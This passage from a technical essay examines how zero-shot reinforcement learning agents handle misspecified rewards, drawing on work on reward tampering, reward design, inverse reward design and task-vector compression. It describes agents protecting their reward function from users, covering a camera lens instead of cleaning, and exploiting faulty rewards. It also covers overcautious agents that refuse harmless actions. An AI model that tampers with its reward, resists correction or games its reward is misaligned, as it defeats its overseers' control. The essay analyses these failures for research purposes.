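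At time k, a "current reward function" agent predicts future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has at k. It maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, where S_t is the state and Θ_k is the reward function at time k. A standard agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), scoring each state with the reward function it has at that time. If a current reward function agent rewrites its reward function tomorrow, the new function doesn't count toward the sum it maximises today.

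One indirect chain remains. Tomorrow's reward function will guide tomorrow's actions, and those actions lead to states that today's function scores. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its present reward function, even from its user. An agent that plans as though it will pursue its present reward for ever has no such reason. The three designs behave differently in the grid:

| Agent | Effect on the reward function | What it gathers |
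|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Passes the user, who corrects it | Diamonds |

The guarantee for the agent in the last row requires two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning it does not itself affect the world. This fails if, for example, other people can read the function and treat the agent differently because of it. The reward must also depend only on the state, not on which reward function is in force. The agent in the middle row requires a further assumption, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

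An FB agent that receives a formula is close to the design in the last row, although Everitt and colleagues do not discuss FB agents. A program computes the agent's task vector once, before the agent acts, so no later action can change it. The successor measure for that vector also predicts the future as if the agent will always follow the same policy, so it in effect ignores later changes of reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning and other methods that learn from the behaviour of other policies, as FB does, may naturally have this property.

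The comparison is weaker when the agent estimates its reward from labelled samples. If someone else collected and labelled them beforehand, the agent still cannot influence the labels, but errors in the labels can make its reward estimate wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot's camera labels a state 1 whenever it sees no dirt, including some recorded states in which a cloth covers the lens. If B can tell a covered lens from a clear one, the estimated reward is high for a covered lens, and the robot may cover its lens because that is easier than cleaning. It would do this without aiming to receive reward. The method in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* for agents with partial observations assumes that each label depends on the true final state. That assumption fails here because the label depends on what the camera saw.

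Everitt and colleagues discuss avoiding this kind of error by applying the reward function to the agent's internal estimate of the hidden state. A robot that remembers the dirt would then get no reward for being unable to see it. This works only if the reward function interprets those estimates correctly.

Some agents, such as the simulated walkers of Grigsby and colleagues, collect their own labels as they act. Their actions can therefore affect the labels and, through them, the next task vector. This gives an agent a reason to manipulate the labels only if its training credited actions with their effect on later task vectors. FB training does not do this, because it evaluates every policy with the task vector held fixed.

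The second argument therefore holds up well for an FB agent with a fixed formula, except that Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they are deployed. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training but leave the details to later work. They also say that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of writing a good reward. The charging robot is an example of this, since it walks through the water without tampering with anything.

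### Whether people notice the mistake

If a simulator is available, the robot's owner can catch a mistake in her reward before the real robot gets wet. She can supply the reward, watch the simulated robot step into the patch, raise the penalty and watch again, all within minutes. The developer could not have tested her reward in advance. With a conventional agent, each attempt would require a new training run.

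The designer may also be able to write a simpler reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a common dilemma in which a reward that is easy to learn from may misstate the aim, while one that states it exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, may give a learner too little guidance. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which often introduce faults. A zero-shot agent has already learned its policies, so the reward only has to identify the right one.

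Estimating the task vector z from labelled states works only if the sample includes some successes. If one training state in 100,000 counts as a success, a random sample of 10,000 labelled states has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. The average that defines z is then zero and gives the agent no information about the task. When success is a single known state g, the user can avoid the problem by setting z = B(g).

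The main evidence on how well people correct rewards by trial and error is less encouraging. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people at four American universities, most of them doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for a small grid world. All 30 had taken an in-depth course on reinforcement learning or used it in research.

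The agent in this world has to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the last step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The participants wrote a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise their choices.

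Booth and colleagues tested the final rewards with value iteration, a method that computes a near-optimal policy for a given reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 47 percent did when the two were as far apart as possible. Therefore, 53 percent of participants had submitted a reward that was invalid for the task as a whole.

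One of the invalid rewards gave −1 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither. Its optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation shows why for the smaller of the study's two grids, where the food can be nine steps from the water. Drinking earns 0.3 per step. At the food, the agent has ten steps on average before thirst returns, and it earns at most 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 more in those steps than it would by drinking. Walking the nine steps back while hungry and thirsty earns 9 × (0.3 + 1) = 11.7 less than drinking would. The trip therefore isn't worth making, even if the agent reaches the food before it becomes thirsty.

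In their comments, 83 percent of participants described ranking the four conditions by how good each seemed, whereas only 30 percent considered how rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants (97 percent) rewarded or punished intermediate conditions, although every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward for not being hungry. People designing rewards for an agent that doesn't need intermediate rewards might well add them out of habit.

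Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did much better than their submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's early reward scored 138,092 with a deep learning algorithm, while the reward they submitted scored 1,031. A separate experiment ranked 5,196 rewards by performance under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, with everything else unchanged, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

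These results partly support the second view. A conventional learner can hide a bad reward by failing to find the reward's optimal policy, or make a good reward look bad by learning slowly. An ideal zero-shot agent would show the optimal policy immediately, as value iteration did for the researchers. Users would also not need to tailor the reward to a learning algorithm, although they could still overfit it to the quirks of one pretrained agent.

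But the user will only see an error if they test the reward in a situation where it fails. Each agent in the study trained in one of twelve layouts, chosen at random, and participants tried only about four rewards on average, so they could easily miss the layouts where a reward failed. Zero-shot agents would make it quick to check all twelve, but a developer would probably have to train a separate agent for each layout, since agents trained on several layouts at once did badly in the experiments by Grigsby and colleagues. The study also covers a single toy task with a known measure of success. On a real task, the user may not have an exact measure to check the behaviour against.

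### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the rewriting of reward functions. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) summarises two early systems. Language to Rewards turns a verbal description into reward parameters for a simulated robot's controller. The controller plans new movements for each reward without further training. Eureka uses GPT-4 to write reward functions as code, trains an agent on each, and then uses GPT-4 to revise the best one. It matched human experts at reward design in 83 percent of 29 environments.

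A high success rate can conceal unwanted behaviour. In one task in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Under Eureka's rewards, the humanoid threw the package there. Eureka revises its reward code using numbers such as the success rate, which do not distinguish a throw from a push.

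Lee and colleagues built a system that also shows videos of the behaviour to a model that can interpret images. When their humanoid leaned on the package with its torso, the system detected this and changed the code to reward forward movement only while both hands touched the package. The humanoid had reached full success on the task early on, when its alignment score, a rating of how well its behaviour followed the instructions, was only 0.30. Further revisions raised the score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the system's average alignment score was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people, but its success rate was slightly below Eureka's. GPT-4.1, another language model, gave the alignment scores, so they show agreement between two models and not necessarily with human judges.

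These experiments support the idea that looking at behaviour exposes faults that scores miss. They also show how much training a zero-shot agent might save. Each humanoid search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, for 10 million simulated steps per policy. A zero-shot agent could produce 40 policies without any new training if its representation included the package, which some humanoid controllers' representations do not.

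Watching a trained policy is not always enough to catch errors, however. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of policies trained on machine-written rewards and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's own scores for simple arm movements (0.78), but poorly for tasks that involved assisting a patient (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Contact force is hard to judge from a video, and in one clip a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

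The benchmark's scores were unreliable too. Of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. To confirm that the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote simple scripts that earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. The human study was small, and both raters had co-written the paper, but the scripts show the flaw without relying on their ratings.

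Faster search can make a poor judge more dangerous. Suppose one candidate reward in a hundred leads to harmful behaviour that the judge rates above everything else. A search over 40 candidates has a 33 percent chance of including at least one such reward, and a search over 1,000 is almost certain to include one. If the search includes one, a system that keeps the highest-rated candidate will choose it. A zero-shot agent makes the larger search practical, so the third argument depends on the quality of the checking as well as its speed.

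### Imitating an imagined video

Another approach, *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), replaces the written reward with a verbal instruction such as "do lunges". A video model generates a short sequence showing the behaviour. For each frame, the system finds the most similar-looking moment in the agent's recorded experience and takes the body's position and movement from it. A pretrained FB agent then imitates the resulting sequence of states without further training.

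The imitation step still uses a reward, though nobody has to write it. The reward for a state is ρᴱ(s)/ρ(s), its frequency in the imagined sequence divided by its frequency in the training data. The task vector is the average of this reward times the state's learned features, φ(s), over the data, and the data frequencies cancel:

z = Σ ρ(s) · [ρᴱ(s)/ρ(s)] · φ(s) = Σ ρᴱ(s) φ(s).

So the system only has to average the features of the imagined states.

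Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, with five runs of each. GPT-4o compared every result with that of a baseline agent. It preferred RLZero to the baseline in 104 of 125 cases (83.2 percent) and GenRL, a method that trains a new policy for each instruction, in 96 (76.8 percent). This difference is small enough to be due to chance. RLZero was much faster, taking about 25 seconds per instruction, while GenRL took three to five hours. RLZero can also imitate existing videos. GPT-4o preferred it to an existing imitation method in 80 percent of comparisons on ten clips for a two-dimensional humanoid and in 100 percent on seven clips for a three-dimensional one.

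People can inspect the imagined video and the matching recorded states before the agent acts, which is the method's main advantage for catching mistakes. Sikchi and colleagues found failures at both stages. The video model could not depict some instructions, and the matching step sometimes confused the walker's head with its legs. A version that skipped the video and mapped language directly to a task vector was harder to inspect and also performed worse, winning 66 percent of comparisons on the walker, compared with 91 percent for the full method.

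Sikchi and colleagues say that their approach bypasses reward hacking because imitation has a unique solution that matches the imagined behaviour, but the reward inside the method makes this doubtful. A video might show a robot standing still 90 percent of the time and waving 10 percent. If standing makes up 45 percent of the training data and waving 1 percent, standing earns 2 per step (90/45) and waving earns 10 (10/1). An agent that fully optimised this reward would wave without stopping. FB agents are imperfect optimisers and the reported behaviour was usually recognisable, but an agent that optimised the reward better could imitate the video less accurately.

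A video can also leave out what matters most. A gentle scratch and a painful one may look almost the same, so a user who approves the imagined sequence has not specified how hard the robot should press.

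## The case for treating a supplied reward as evidence

A user who watches a simulated robot and approves its behaviour has approved it only in the situations she saw. If the simulator had no stairs, the value her reward formula assigns to stairs is accidental. An agent that knew which situations she had considered could work this out and avoid the stairs or ask about them. The strongest argument for treating a supplied reward as evidence about the intended one is that it would give some protection against errors nobody has noticed, which testing and correction don't address.

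### Working back from the supplied reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a calculation. It assumes that a designer writes her reward with a particular environment in mind, called the design environment. The better a reward makes the robot behave there, by her own standards, the more likely she is to choose it.

Rewards in their method are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w stand for the weights of the intended reward and w̃ for those of the supplied reward. Let φ̃ be the feature totals that the robot is expected to collect when it pursues w̃ in the design environment. The designer values that behaviour at w·φ̃, and the probability that she supplies w̃ is

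P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at high β she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. Without this division, weights that rate all behaviour highly would look probable whatever she wrote. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible intended reward after seeing the supplied one:

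P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w),

where P(w) is the agent's prior probability for w. The supplied weights affect the posterior only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in the design environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

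### A terrain the designer never considered

Suppose a robot in the design environment can reach its target by taking four steps along a dirt road or two steps across grass. A dirt step has a value of −1. The robot thinks the designer is equally likely to value a grass step at −1 or −5. The design environment has no lava, but the robot considers three possible values for a lava step, +1, 0 and −10, and gives each a probability of one third.

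The designer supplies a reward with −5 for grass and nothing for lava, and the robot takes the road. To keep Z simple, assume that half the rewards she could have written lead to the road and half to the grass, and let β = 1. The road is worth −4 to her in every case. The grass route is worth −2 if grass costs 1 and −10 if it costs 5. The probability that she writes a reward leading to the road is therefore

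- e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12 if grass costs 1, and
- e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.998 if grass costs 5.

The agent's probability that grass is penalized rises from 50 to 89 percent. Its beliefs about lava do not change, because neither route crosses lava. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z, and each of its three possible values keeps a probability of one third. The 0 that the designer's formula gives to lava does not affect the result.

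In a new environment, the robot can reach the target by taking seven dirt steps, for a total reward of −7, or three dirt steps and one lava step. Its choice depends on how it uses its beliefs.

| Rule for valuing lava | Value used | Worth of lava route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the supplied reward literally | 0 | −3 | Lava |
| Average over the posterior | −3 | −6 | Lava |
| Assume the worst case | −10 | −13 | Dirt |
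| Assume the best case | +1 | −2 | Lava |

Averaging fails here because the agent acts as though it were certain of the mean reward, which is also why Ollivier's zero-shot agents do not hedge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They tried choosing the worst weights once for a whole trajectory and choosing them separately at each step. Choosing at each step was much more reliable, probably because the sample then needs only one bad value for each terrain, rather than a single set of weights that is bad for every terrain at once.

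Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. Suppose the agent scores each route by how much better it is than the lava route. The dirt route is then worth −5, −4 or +6, depending on the value of lava. Its worst case is −5, while the lava route always scores 0, so an agent that plans for the worst case takes the lava route. In general, such an agent keeps to its reference behaviour unless an alternative is better under every reward in the sample. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, the average features of the behaviour in the design environment worked best. They suspect this was because their test maps resembled the design maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

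### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world with target, dirt, grass and lava cells. The design maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were about 5 percent lava. The experiment measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise every terrain, but the supplied lava weight had made no difference in the design maps. A second version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every cell in the design maps, but in the test maps one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for these false targets. The inverse reward design agent inferred that a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in the design maps, so it chose a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, this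 agent entered lava less often than the literal agent.

The harder versions gave the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no indicator for lava. When the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the method worked about as well as before. When she instead used a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, both agents did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the inference had to work from its labels. A zero-shot agent could face a similar problem if its backward function gives an unfamiliar object nearly the same numbers as a familiar one.

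Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the rewards at random in the simple versions of these tests and set them by hand in the others, rather than taking them from real designers. The results support the inference and the planning, but they leave open whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

### Zero-shot agents that have to discover their reward

Some recent zero-shot agents also track uncertainty about their reward, using similar mathematics for another purpose. Their user has neither a reward formula nor a set of labelled states, so the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it.

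Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, developed the OpTI-BFM method for this setting, and Rupf and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. At each step the agent fits a task vector ẑ to the rewards it has seen so far, using least squares with a small penalty on large values. It also updates a matrix V = λI + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, summed over the states it has visited, where φ(s) is the state's feature vector, I the identity matrix and λ a small constant. The plausible task vectors are those that satisfy

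(z − ẑ)ᵀ V (z − ẑ) ≤ c²,

where c sets the size of this confidence set. If every terrain has its own feature, V simply counts visits, and the agent knows the reward of a terrain it has visited n times to within c/√(λ+n). With λ = 1, the margin is c for a terrain it has never visited and c/10 after 99 visits.

The agent then chooses the policy whose return would be highest if the most favourable plausible reward were the true one. That means maximising

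ψ(s,z)·ẑ + c √(ψ(s,z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s,z)),

where ψ(s,z) stands for the successor features of the policy for z. The first term is the predicted return, and the second is larger for policies that spend time where the reward is uncertain. This is the best-case rule in the table above. It makes sense for learning, because the agent either finds a high reward or discovers that there isn't one.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return lost while learning over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the length of the task vector. A hundredfold increase in episodes therefore cuts the bound on the average loss per episode by a factor of about ten. The proof covers a version that changes its policy only between episodes, and it requires perfect successor features, exact optimisation of the formula above, and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. If the features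 cannot express the reward exactly, the bound grows at least in proportion to n, so the average loss may never disappear.

In experiments with an FB agent on twelve tasks for three simulated bodies, OpTI-BFM took at most five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match an agent that had 50,000 labelled states. A variant that chose when to ask for a reward label did equally well on the easier tasks with less than a tenth as many labels. In a maze with a reward in only one area, the agent explored the whole maze before settling in the rewarded area.

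*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) proposes a similar rule and tests it in a grid of 81 cells, using agents with nine features. The agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 noisy observations of the reward. The paper bounds the agent's loss in terms of its remaining uncertainty but does not derive a final rate. The agent's exploration was limited by which places its features could distinguish. When each feature marked a cluster of cells, for example, the agent had no reason to visit the far corners of a cluster it had already entered. A cautious agent built on the same features would have the same limitation, because its caution could not take into account differences that those features do not represent.

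Ollivier suggests meta-reinforcement learning for rewards that are not fully known. A meta-learner gets its expectations from training on many rewarded tasks, which helps when the new reward resembles the old ones. Grigsby and colleagues tested agents that had to reach hidden goals in unknown wind, with no training goals in one quarter of the area. When the test goals were in that quarter, the zero-shot mode of their hybrid agent did much better than a conventional meta-learner. The zero-shot mode kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training runs had lasted only three episodes. On a robot-arm benchmark, however, both the zero-shot and reward-following modes of the hybrid failed on all five kinds of manipulation that it had not trained on.

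### An unknown reward and a wrong one

All these agents are uncertain about what the supplied reward is. None of them accounts for the possibility that it differs from the intended reward, and observing more rewards cannot reveal the difference.

Suppose the designer in the lava example forgot about lava, so the program that computes her reward returns 0 there. An optimistic agent assumes lava's value could be as high as +1, so it takes the lava route. It observes a reward of 0, and its confidence set shrinks around 0. The agent now knows the supplied reward better, but it is also more confident in a value the designer would consider wrong. If the program had returned −10, the agent would have walked into lava before learning that it is bad. An agent using inverse reward design doesn't treat the program's output for lava as evidence of what the designer wants, so it stays uncertain about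 lava until she provides evidence about it.

Seeking uncertainty and avoiding it can both be reasonable, depending on whether the agent trusts its reward signal. An agent that trusts the signal gains by seeking out uncertain states, since each visit gives it accurate information about its task. If the signal may be wrong in unfamiliar states, visiting them exposes the agent to danger without giving it reliable information, so a cautious agent avoids them.

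Making OpTI-BFM pessimistic would add almost no caution when a user supplies a reward formula. Replacing the plus sign in OpTI-BFM's own formula with a minus would make the agent avoid states whose rewards it had not observed, but the user's formula in effect labels every state, so the confidence set would shrink to almost nothing. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* also takes the reward samples it receives as correct and looks for a better task vector for them. Such methods can narrow the gap between the supplied and the effective reward, but narrowing the gap between the supplied and the intended reward requires evidence about the person who wrote the reward.

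### The cost of the inference

Inverse reward design takes a lot of computation because calculating the normalising constant Z requires finding the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written, and each reward poses a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One used a finite sample of rewards, and the other treated the behaviour from the design environment as a set of demonstrations by the designer, with more demonstrations for a more skilful designer. Even so, they describe planning as a bottleneck.

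A zero-shot agent could avoid much of this computation. Its successor features already predict what a policy will encounter, so ψ(s₀,z̃), computed from the starting state s₀ for the supplied task vector z̃, could replace φ̃. OpTI-BFM compares 128 candidate task vectors at every step, and a complete step takes about 3.6 milliseconds on a graphics card. Comparing 10,000 candidate rewards at the same rate would take about 0.3 seconds.

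None of the work described above combines inverse reward design with a behavioural foundation model, and Rupf and colleagues note that none of the reward-learning research they cite is aimed at such models. Combining the two would probably raise two difficulties. First, a plan for the worst case over a whole trajectory may not be optimal for any single reward function, so the agent may have no policy for it. Taking the worst case at each step does define an ordinary reward, the lowest value of w·φ(s) over the sampled weights, but this minimum is usually not a weighted sum of the features. Compressing it into a task vector could blur the low values around a hazard, which matter most. Second, the agent needs a record of the situations the designer considered. Since current zero-shot agents perform poorly across several environments, the most practical record might be the starting positions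 and simulated runs that the designer watched.

### Dependence on a model of the designer

The robot that can reach its charging point through a wet patch shows why such a record is useful. Suppose its owner first tries a penalty of 1 in a test room where the wet route takes five steps, as it does at home, but the dry route takes only six. The dry route is worth 5.31 and the wet one 5.18, so the robot stays dry and she is satisfied. At home the dry route takes eight steps and is worth 4.30, while the wet route is still worth 5.18, so a robot that takes her reward literally will choose the wet route.

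Suppose an inverse reward design agent initially considers penalties of 0, 1 and 3 equally likely. With β = 1 and the same simplification of Z as before, the behaviour in the test room raises the probability of a penalty of 3 to 48 percent. With a penalty of 3, the wet route at home is worth only 3.72, so a worst-case planner takes the dry route. Penalising the robot for leaving familiar states could fail to prevent this error, because the robot has encountered wet floor before.

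If the agent wrongly assumes that she tested her reward at home, the same calculation lowers the probability of a penalty of 3 to 19 percent, because the agent concludes that she saw the robot walk through the water and accepted it. At β = 10, which represents a very skilful designer, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. A user who types a reward and runs it at once may not have tested it anywhere, in which case even a correct record gives the agent nothing to infer from.

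The reward-design experiment by Booth and colleagues gives the model mixed support. Many of the faulty rewards failed only when food and water were far apart, and inverse reward design could catch errors like these, which appear only in some layouts. But others failed even in the easy layout, and most participants ranked conditions by how good they seemed, while the model assumes that designers choose rewards for the behaviour they produce. If an agent given the reward that made it optimal to drink forever assumed that a competent designer had checked this behaviour, it would conclude that she wanted it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of errors is simple, and they leave systematic mistakes and tests with real designers to later work.

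The agent's caution also depends on its prior. In the lava example, the agent was cautious only because −10 was among the values it considered. If the list had contained only +1 and 0, it would have walked into the lava under every rule in the table. A longer list makes the agent safer, but it also gives a worst-case planner more reasons to refuse.

### Too much caution

An agent that avoids whatever its designer did not consider will avoid good things too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. A household robot might refuse to cross a rug if its owner had tested her reward in an empty simulated room.

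More evidence from the designer can reduce this caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each one as an observation of the same intended reward. The agent could then learn about rugs from an environment that contains one. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), the agent asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions it expects to be most informative. This method did substantially better than ordinary inverse reward design in test environments. It can also learn from comparisons between two imperfect behaviours, so the designer does not have to know the best one.

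Asking the designer questions takes up their time and reduces the speed that makes zero-shot agents attractive. Questions also work best before the robot sets out. A robot that stops in front of a rug can wait for its owner to reply, but a self-driving car that meets something unfamiliar on a motorway may have to act before anyone can answer, and stopping there is not always safe.

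## Whether the agent optimises the reward it was given

Editing a reward formula corrects an agent only if the agent pursues the reward that the formula expresses. A zero-shot agent pursues the effective reward, which is the part of the supplied reward that its task vector can represent. Losing the rest can hurt a user whose reward was correct, but it can also protect a user from mistakes in the reward.

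### How a reward becomes a task vector

Let φ(s) stand for the d features an agent has learned, which for an FB agent are the components of B(s). Its effective reward is always a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·z. The usual way to choose z is least squares, which minimises the average squared error over recorded states, E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²]. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each component of z is zero, which gives

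E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z) φ(s)] = 0, and hence z = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[r(s)φ(s)].

The first equation splits the user's reward into a weighted sum of the features and a remainder that averages to zero when multiplied by any feature. The remainder has no effect on z, so the user could double it, reverse its sign or delete it and get the same policy. FB training makes E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ] close to the identity matrix, so for an FB agent the formula reduces to the average of r(s)B(s). Touati and Ollivier state the consequence: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

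How much return the agent can lose this way depends on δ, the largest gap between the supplied and the effective reward in any state. A policy's discounted times add up to 1/(1−γ), so swapping one reward for the other changes its return by at most δ/(1−γ). An agent that is optimal for the effective reward therefore falls short of the best return on the supplied reward by at most 2δ/(1−γ), because switching to the effective reward can lower the best policy's return and raise the agent's own, each by up to δ/(1−γ). Least squares minimises the mean squared error rather than δ, and that mean can stay tiny when the error affects few states. If one state in 10,000 carries a penalty of 5 and the agent misses it completely, the mean squared error rises by only 0.0025.

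### A lost penalty and a lost exploit

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, at positions −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5, and all ten appear equally often in the data. The agent starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay. Its only feature is its position, x. The user wants it to reach the right end without entering the two middle cells, so the reward she intends, and supplies, is 1 per step at the right end and −5 per step in each middle cell.

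With one feature, the task vector z is the average of r times x divided by the average of x². The average of x² is 8.25. The goal contributes 1 × 4.5/10 = 0.45 to the average of r times x. The penalties at −0.5 and 0.5 contribute 0.25 and −0.25, so they cancel. z is therefore 0.45/8.25 = 0.0545 with or without the penalties.

The effective reward, 0.0545x, rises to the right, so the agent walks to the right end and stays there. At γ = 0.9, it earns 0.9⁹/(1−0.9) = 3.87 at the goal but loses 5 × (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) = 6.23 on the way. Its return is −2.36, whereas staying put would have earned 0.

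If the user types +5 for the middle cells by mistake, an exact optimiser walks to the first middle cell and stops there, because 5 per step is better than 1. The agent with one feature still computes a task vector of 0.0545 and walks to the goal. The table gives the returns under the reward the user intended.

| Reward typed for the middle cells | Exact optimiser | Agent with one feature |
|---|---|---|
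| −5, as intended | Stays put: 0 | Walks to the goal: −2.36 |
| +5, by mistake | Stops in a middle cell: −32.8 | Walks to the goal: −2.36 |

Compression can therefore erase a safeguard or an exploit, and it does both by the same arithmetic.

Adding a second feature, x² − 8.25, changes both results. The feature is high at the two ends of the corridor and low in the middle. With the correct penalties, the effective reward becomes 1.85 at the left end, about −1.4 in the middle cells and 2.34 at the right end, so the agent now stays where it is, as it should. With the mistyped bonus, the effective reward is highest in the middle, so the agent goes there and stops. The extra feature reduces the careful user's loss by 2.36 and increases the careless user's by about 30.

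The cancellation was exact only because the penalised cells lay on either side of the centre. Other positions produce stranger results. If the penalties are at −1.5 and −0.5, z rises to 0.176, so the penalties raise the effective reward for walking through them. If they are at 0.5 and 1.5, z falls to −0.067 and the agent stays at the left end. That is the right behaviour, although the effective reward is now highest there, where the user's formula gives 0.

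### Why narrow rewards go first

Practical agents have dozens or hundreds of features, but a milder form of the same problem appears in experiments. Touati and Ollivier trained FB agents in a grid maze with four rooms and gave a reward of 1 only in the exact goal cell. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, where it earned nothing. Maps of the predicted values were blurred around the goal with 25 dimensions and much less blurred with 75. In their other environments, performance also rose with the number of dimensions, and the best setting matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals.

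Touati and Ollivier expected this blurring. In the successor measure, which FB approximates, rewards that change slowly from place to place count for a lot, because the agent is likely to find a similar reward after several more steps. Rewards that change sharply between neighbouring states largely average out.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in the corridor for a policy that steps left or right at random and stays put when it hits an end wall. If one random step multiplies a pattern of rewards by μ on average, the successor measure multiplies it by 1/(1−γμ). This multiplier is 6.9 for a pattern that slopes gently from one end to the other (μ = 0.95), but only 0.54 for one that flips sign from each cell to the next (μ = −0.95). An approximation with few dimensions makes the smallest error by keeping the patterns with the largest multipliers. The constant pattern has the largest,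 but it does not affect which policy is best. The gentle slope has the second largest. It takes opposite values in the two middle cells, so two equal penalties there cancel, as they did with the position feature.

This calculation covers one policy, but FB has to use the same B for all its policies. The experiments support the expected preference for smooth rewards, but Touati and Ollivier do not claim it as a theorem.

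If the preference holds widely, an agent with too few dimensions would tend to keep the goal and lose the safeguard. Goals such as "move right" and "keep the pelvis low" describe rewards that vary smoothly over many states, while a safeguard against a wet patch one step wide depends on a narrow feature of the map. Blurring could also hide narrow exploits, such as a single tile with a faulty reward. But the simulated cars that stopped on a slip road in experiments by Pan and colleagues were exploiting a reward for average speed. That reward varies across every state of the road, so blurring would probably have left it intact.

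Touati and Ollivier also tried adding forbidden positions after training, in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. The trajectories they show reach the target and avoid the forbidden positions, although a monster forced a detour in the game. They subtracted the forbidden positions' vectors directly, with a weight λ, instead of estimating penalties from labelled states. A forbidden position therefore counts fully even if it is rare in the data, and the user can raise λ if the agent comes too close. But raising λ cannot restore a distinction that B lacks. In the corridor with one feature, the two forbidden cells contribute λ × (0.5 − 0.5), which is zero for every λ. Touati and Ollivier report no success rates for these tests, so the tests show that an agent can respect a prohibition added after training, but not how reliably it does so.

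### How the choice of states hides a danger

When an agent cannot fit a reward exactly, least squares gives more weight to the states that appear most often. In the corridor with penalties at 0.5 and 1.5, the agent with one feature correctly stayed at the left end. Its direction is decided by the sign of z, which depends on the sum of reward times position over the sample. If every cell appears equally often, that sum is proportional to 4.5 − 2.5 − 7.5 = −5.5.

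Suppose instead that the people who recorded the data avoided the two dangerous cells, so each appears only a fifth as often as the others. The danger then carries less weight in the sum, which becomes 4.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.5. The agent now walks straight through both cells, for a return of −1.74, although the user supplied the same reward and the agent has the same feature.

With enough features to fit the reward exactly, rarity would matter less, because one example of each cell would be enough. In practice, a random sample of labelled states can miss a rare danger or a rare success. A user who knows about a danger can add extra copies of it to the sample or give it more weight. This reduces accuracy somewhat elsewhere, and it works only for dangers she has thought of.

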